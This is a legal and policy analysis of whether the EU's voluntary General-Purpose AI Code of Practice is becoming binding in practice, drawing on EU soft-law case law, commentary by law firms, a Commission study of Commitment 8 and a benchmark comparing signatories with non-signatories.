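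The disinformation code shows that a voluntary text can become more binding within seven years, but it is an imperfect guide to what will happen to the EU Code. The Commission could convert the disinformation code into a code of conduct under the DSA without a new law because the DSA already had a procedure for such codes. Unlike the DSA, the AI Act requires no independent audit of signatories' commitments and has no recital under which a provider's unexplained refusal to take part counts against it. Its closest equivalent to a conversion procedure was the power to grant a code general validity, which the legislators have just repealed.

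### What the EU Court has decided about soft law

Lawyers use "soft law" for official texts that influence behaviour without binding anyone. The Court of Justice set out its basic approach to such texts in *Grimaldi* (1989). Salvatore Grimaldi, who had worked in Belgium, sought compensation for a hand condition that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases. He relied on Commission recommendations about which diseases member states should compensate. The Court held that recommendations give individuals no enforceable rights. But it held that national courts must take them into consideration, in particular where they clarify national rules that implement them or where they supplement binding EU law.

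*Grimaldi* does not apply directly to the EU Code, because independent experts wrote the Code and no EU institution adopted it as a recommendation. The Commission's guidelines and its opinion on the Code's adequacy are closer to the recommendations covered by that ruling. Still, the Code supplements Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, and the Act gives it a role in showing compliance, so a judge would probably want to consider it.

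Suppose a software firm builds a product on a non-signatory's model and sues the provider over a ten-week wait for technical information. Article 53 requires the provider to make this information available but sets no deadline for answering requests. The final Transparency chapter gives signatories 14 days, as the law firm William Fry noted in 2025. A court could treat that deadline as evidence of what is reasonable, but it could not hold the provider liable simply for missing it.

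The second leading case, *FBF v ACPR* (2021), concerned guidelines from the European Banking Authority on how banks should design and supervise retail products. France's banking supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it would comply with them, and the French banking federation challenged the announcement in a French court. The Court of Justice held that the guidelines were not binding, so the federation could not have asked the EU courts to annul them directly. But the French court could ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid. The Court then found that the Authority had stayed within the powers legislators had given it.

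The judgment helps non-signatories in principle. A provider could argue that the Commission had exceeded its powers if it used guidelines to demand something that Article 55 does not require. The route to court would differ, because the Commission enforces these duties itself. The provider would probably have to wait for a fine or another binding decision and then challenge it. Few companies would want to risk a fine to test this argument, so most would probably comply with the guidelines.

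A text written outside the EU institutions can also acquire legal status. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about faulty rock filling that damaged a Dublin youth centre, the Court held that a harmonised standard formed part of EU law although a private body had written it. The Court relied partly on the fact that the Commission had requested and supervised the standard, and that the standard took legal effect through publication in the Official Journal. The EU Code also had official involvement, since the AI Office facilitated it and the Commission assessed it. But the Code has no equivalent of citation in the Official Journal and creates no presumption of conformity, so it is hard to argue that a court should treat it as law.

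### How lawyers and officials use the Code

Doubts about whether the Code is voluntary began within days of its publication, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI guide 'leaves key questions unresolved'* (2025). William Fry's lawyers, who warned of a two-tier system, also suggested in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that for many providers the Code "may no longer be truly voluntary in practice". A company that refused the Code would have to show regulators how it would meet or exceed the same obligations.

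Mishcon de Reya similarly thought the Code's structure could inspire a binding framework. The legal blog Privacy World suggested that some developers may not have signed because they feared the Code would become a binding standard in practice.

William Fry's argument is incomplete. Because the AI Act imposes duties on providers, they would have to be able to show that they meet it even without a code. The argument is stronger if officials compare a provider's methods with the Code's measures rather than with the duties themselves. The Commission's suggestion of a gap analysis is some evidence that they will.

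In an account of the first information requests, the lawyer Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code by now, or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act requires a provider that does not sign to comply another way with its legal duties, rather than with the Code's chapters. For example, a developer without a systemic-risk model owes nothing under the safety chapter. This may just be loose wording, and it is Mätzler's, not the AI Office's. But if lawyers who deal with the Office describe the law like this, their clients will probably prepare on that basis.

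The requests themselves are less informative, because nobody seems to have published them in full. The subjects that Virkkunen listed appear in the Code's safety chapter, but Article 55 also requires security, and anyone checking an evaluation would naturally ask about outside testing. It would be more revealing if the Office asked a non-signatory for a document that exists only under the Code, such as a safety and security framework.

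### The October 2026 study of Commitment 8

The clearest example of officials treating the Code like a law is a study of who is responsible for risk within a company. The EU Publications Office issued the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) on 28 October. The catalogue names the Commission's department for digital policy as its author. The study covers the three measures in Commitment 8:

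- Measure 8.1, the main subject, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works.
- Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- Measure 8.3 concerns a healthy risk culture.

The study interprets the measures as lawyers interpret legislation, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of each measure. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*. Under *effet utile*, courts prefer a reading that makes a provision effective. The study then compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and, for Measure 8.1, a detailed checklist.

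This could make the Code more rigid even if its text stays the same. Measure 8.1 lets a signatory organise itself in its own way, but a signatory that does so loses the presumption that its arrangement is enough. A small laboratory might, for a good reason such as a shortage of qualified staff, have a head of security who both owns the risk of cyberattacks and monitors how well the company manages it. Once there is a checklist, an official can ask about every missing item, and the laboratory may decide that hiring another manager is easier than defending its arrangement. Businesses in Britain similarly kept paying for yearly tests of their kettles.

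But the study is not evidence that the Commission has adopted this interpretation. Its abstract presents the work as an answer to a research question and makes recommendations to providers, and the Commission often publishes studies without endorsing their conclusions. Using legal methods does not give the text legal force either, since lawyers interpret private contracts in much the same way. The study's checklist would become important if the AI Office began citing it in requests or decisions.

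### Companies, researchers and other laws

Some signatories have begun to describe their safety work in the Code's terms. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI set out how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the Code at the end of July 2026, just before enforcement began. This is to be expected from a signatory, and it does not show how much OpenAI changed, because a company can match its existing practices to the Code without altering any of them.

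In May 2024, more than a year before the Code came out, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The Code's first commitment therefore built on a promise that leading developers had already made. If a non-signatory has such a framework today, that is only weak evidence of the Code's influence.

There is also no documented case of California, or any other legislature, copying from the Code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses the Code's requirement for a framework alongside SB 53, a Californian law of 2025 that requires large developers to publish one, but the two texts share only a common background. SB 53 still reduces what a large developer gains in practice by rejecting the EU's safety chapter. If the Californian law covers the company, it must publish a framework anyway, so refusing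 saves it less work.

Researchers also use the Code as a reference. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) matches its tests to the Code's measures. The assessment criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* include a risk officer, an internal audit function and a strong risk culture, which resemble parts of Commitment 8. Such work spreads the Code's vocabulary and could eventually influence what experts regard as good practice.

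*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 developers on openness. Four of these developers, responsible for 18 of the models, had signed the Code. The signatories' average score was 27.6, compared with 26.3 for the rest.

| Subject | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
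| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The benchmark's designers conclude that signing does not lead to greater openness about training data or computing costs. They think the non-signatories did better on several subjects because more of them publish their models' weights, which involves disclosing how a model works.

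The comparison does not measure compliance with the Code. Much of the information covered by the Transparency chapter goes to the AI Office and business customers, not to the public, so a signatory could follow the chapter fully and still score badly. The small difference also does not show that non-signatories are following the Code anyway, because the Code may simply have little effect on what companies publish.

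### Testing the claim that the Code is already mandatory

The EU Code does not yet show the signs that an optional code has become mandatory. Large developers openly use alternatives, no court has used the Code's wording to define what a duty requires, and there is no public evidence that customers or insurers insist on the Code. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI rejected two of its three chapters. Both have sold or released models for well over a year since then, and neither has been fined for breaching the duties that the Code supports.

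However, the absence of fines is weak evidence. The Commission has had little time to impose any, and has not yet fined anyone under these articles, signatory or not. It is reportedly preparing formal investigations of two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, which is at least inconsistent with the idea that it is punishing non-signatories first.

The looseness of the safety chapter is a better argument against the claim, because a rule that lets each company set its own threshold does not constrain anyone very tightly, even if everyone has to follow it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, notes that providers' own criteria still partly determine what compliance means. Companies decide what counts as safe, which result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena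 proposes a public classification that would reveal these choices without dictating them.

But this argument does not apply equally to the whole Code. William Fry list several precise provisions in the other two chapters. Besides the 14 days for answering business customers, signatories must respect machine-readable signals, such as robots.txt files, that tell web crawlers to keep out. The documentation form allows 400 words for describing the training process, up from 200 in a draft. The safety chapter also has precise deadlines for reporting incidents. An official judging whether a non-signatory acted without undue delay will find it convenient to start from those deadlines. Provisions like these are the most likely to become rules in practice, because they are easy to check and the AI Act contains no competing figure.

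Testing could harden by another route, through the AI Act itself, because Article 55's demand for state-of-the-art evaluation binds non-signatories too. This could happen in stages:

1. The Code asks signatories to use qualified outside evaluators.
2. Most of the leading laboratories have signed, so outside evaluation becomes normal among them.
3. Evaluators gain experience, and experts come to regard their work as part of state-of-the-art testing.
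4. The Commission argues that a non-signatory which relies only on its own staff has fallen below the state of the art, and so has broken Article 55.

At the last stage the Commission would not need to mention the Code, and the provider could not defend itself by saying it never signed. The provider could still argue that common practice differs from the state of the art, or that its own method is better. HSE makes a similar distinction when it tells its staff not to demand a precaution just because a few careful firms have adopted it. The provider's argument would be harder to win if nearly every leading competitor had followed the practice for years.

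This route applies only to evaluation. Article 55 does not mention the state of the art when it requires "adequate" cybersecurity and reporting "without undue delay". Industry practice could also help interpret those words, but the link would be weaker.

William Fry's description therefore seems premature for the Code as a whole, though it may prove right about parts of it. For now, providers usually start from the Code when they talk to the AI Office, but they can start elsewhere if they are willing to explain more. Meta can afford that extra work, but a small developer may find it too expensive and sign for that reason alone.

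The first formal decision against a non-signatory will show more clearly than any current evidence whether the Code is becoming binding. If the Commission uses the company's own results to explain why its testing failed to meet Article 55, the Code will have remained optional. If the Commission mainly lists measures in the Code that the company did not carry out, it will be treating the Code as law, and the company will have a good ground for appeal. The AI Office's response to a well-supported gap analysis would be just as informative, but it may never become public, because a case normally ends without a decision when the company's explanation satisfies officials.
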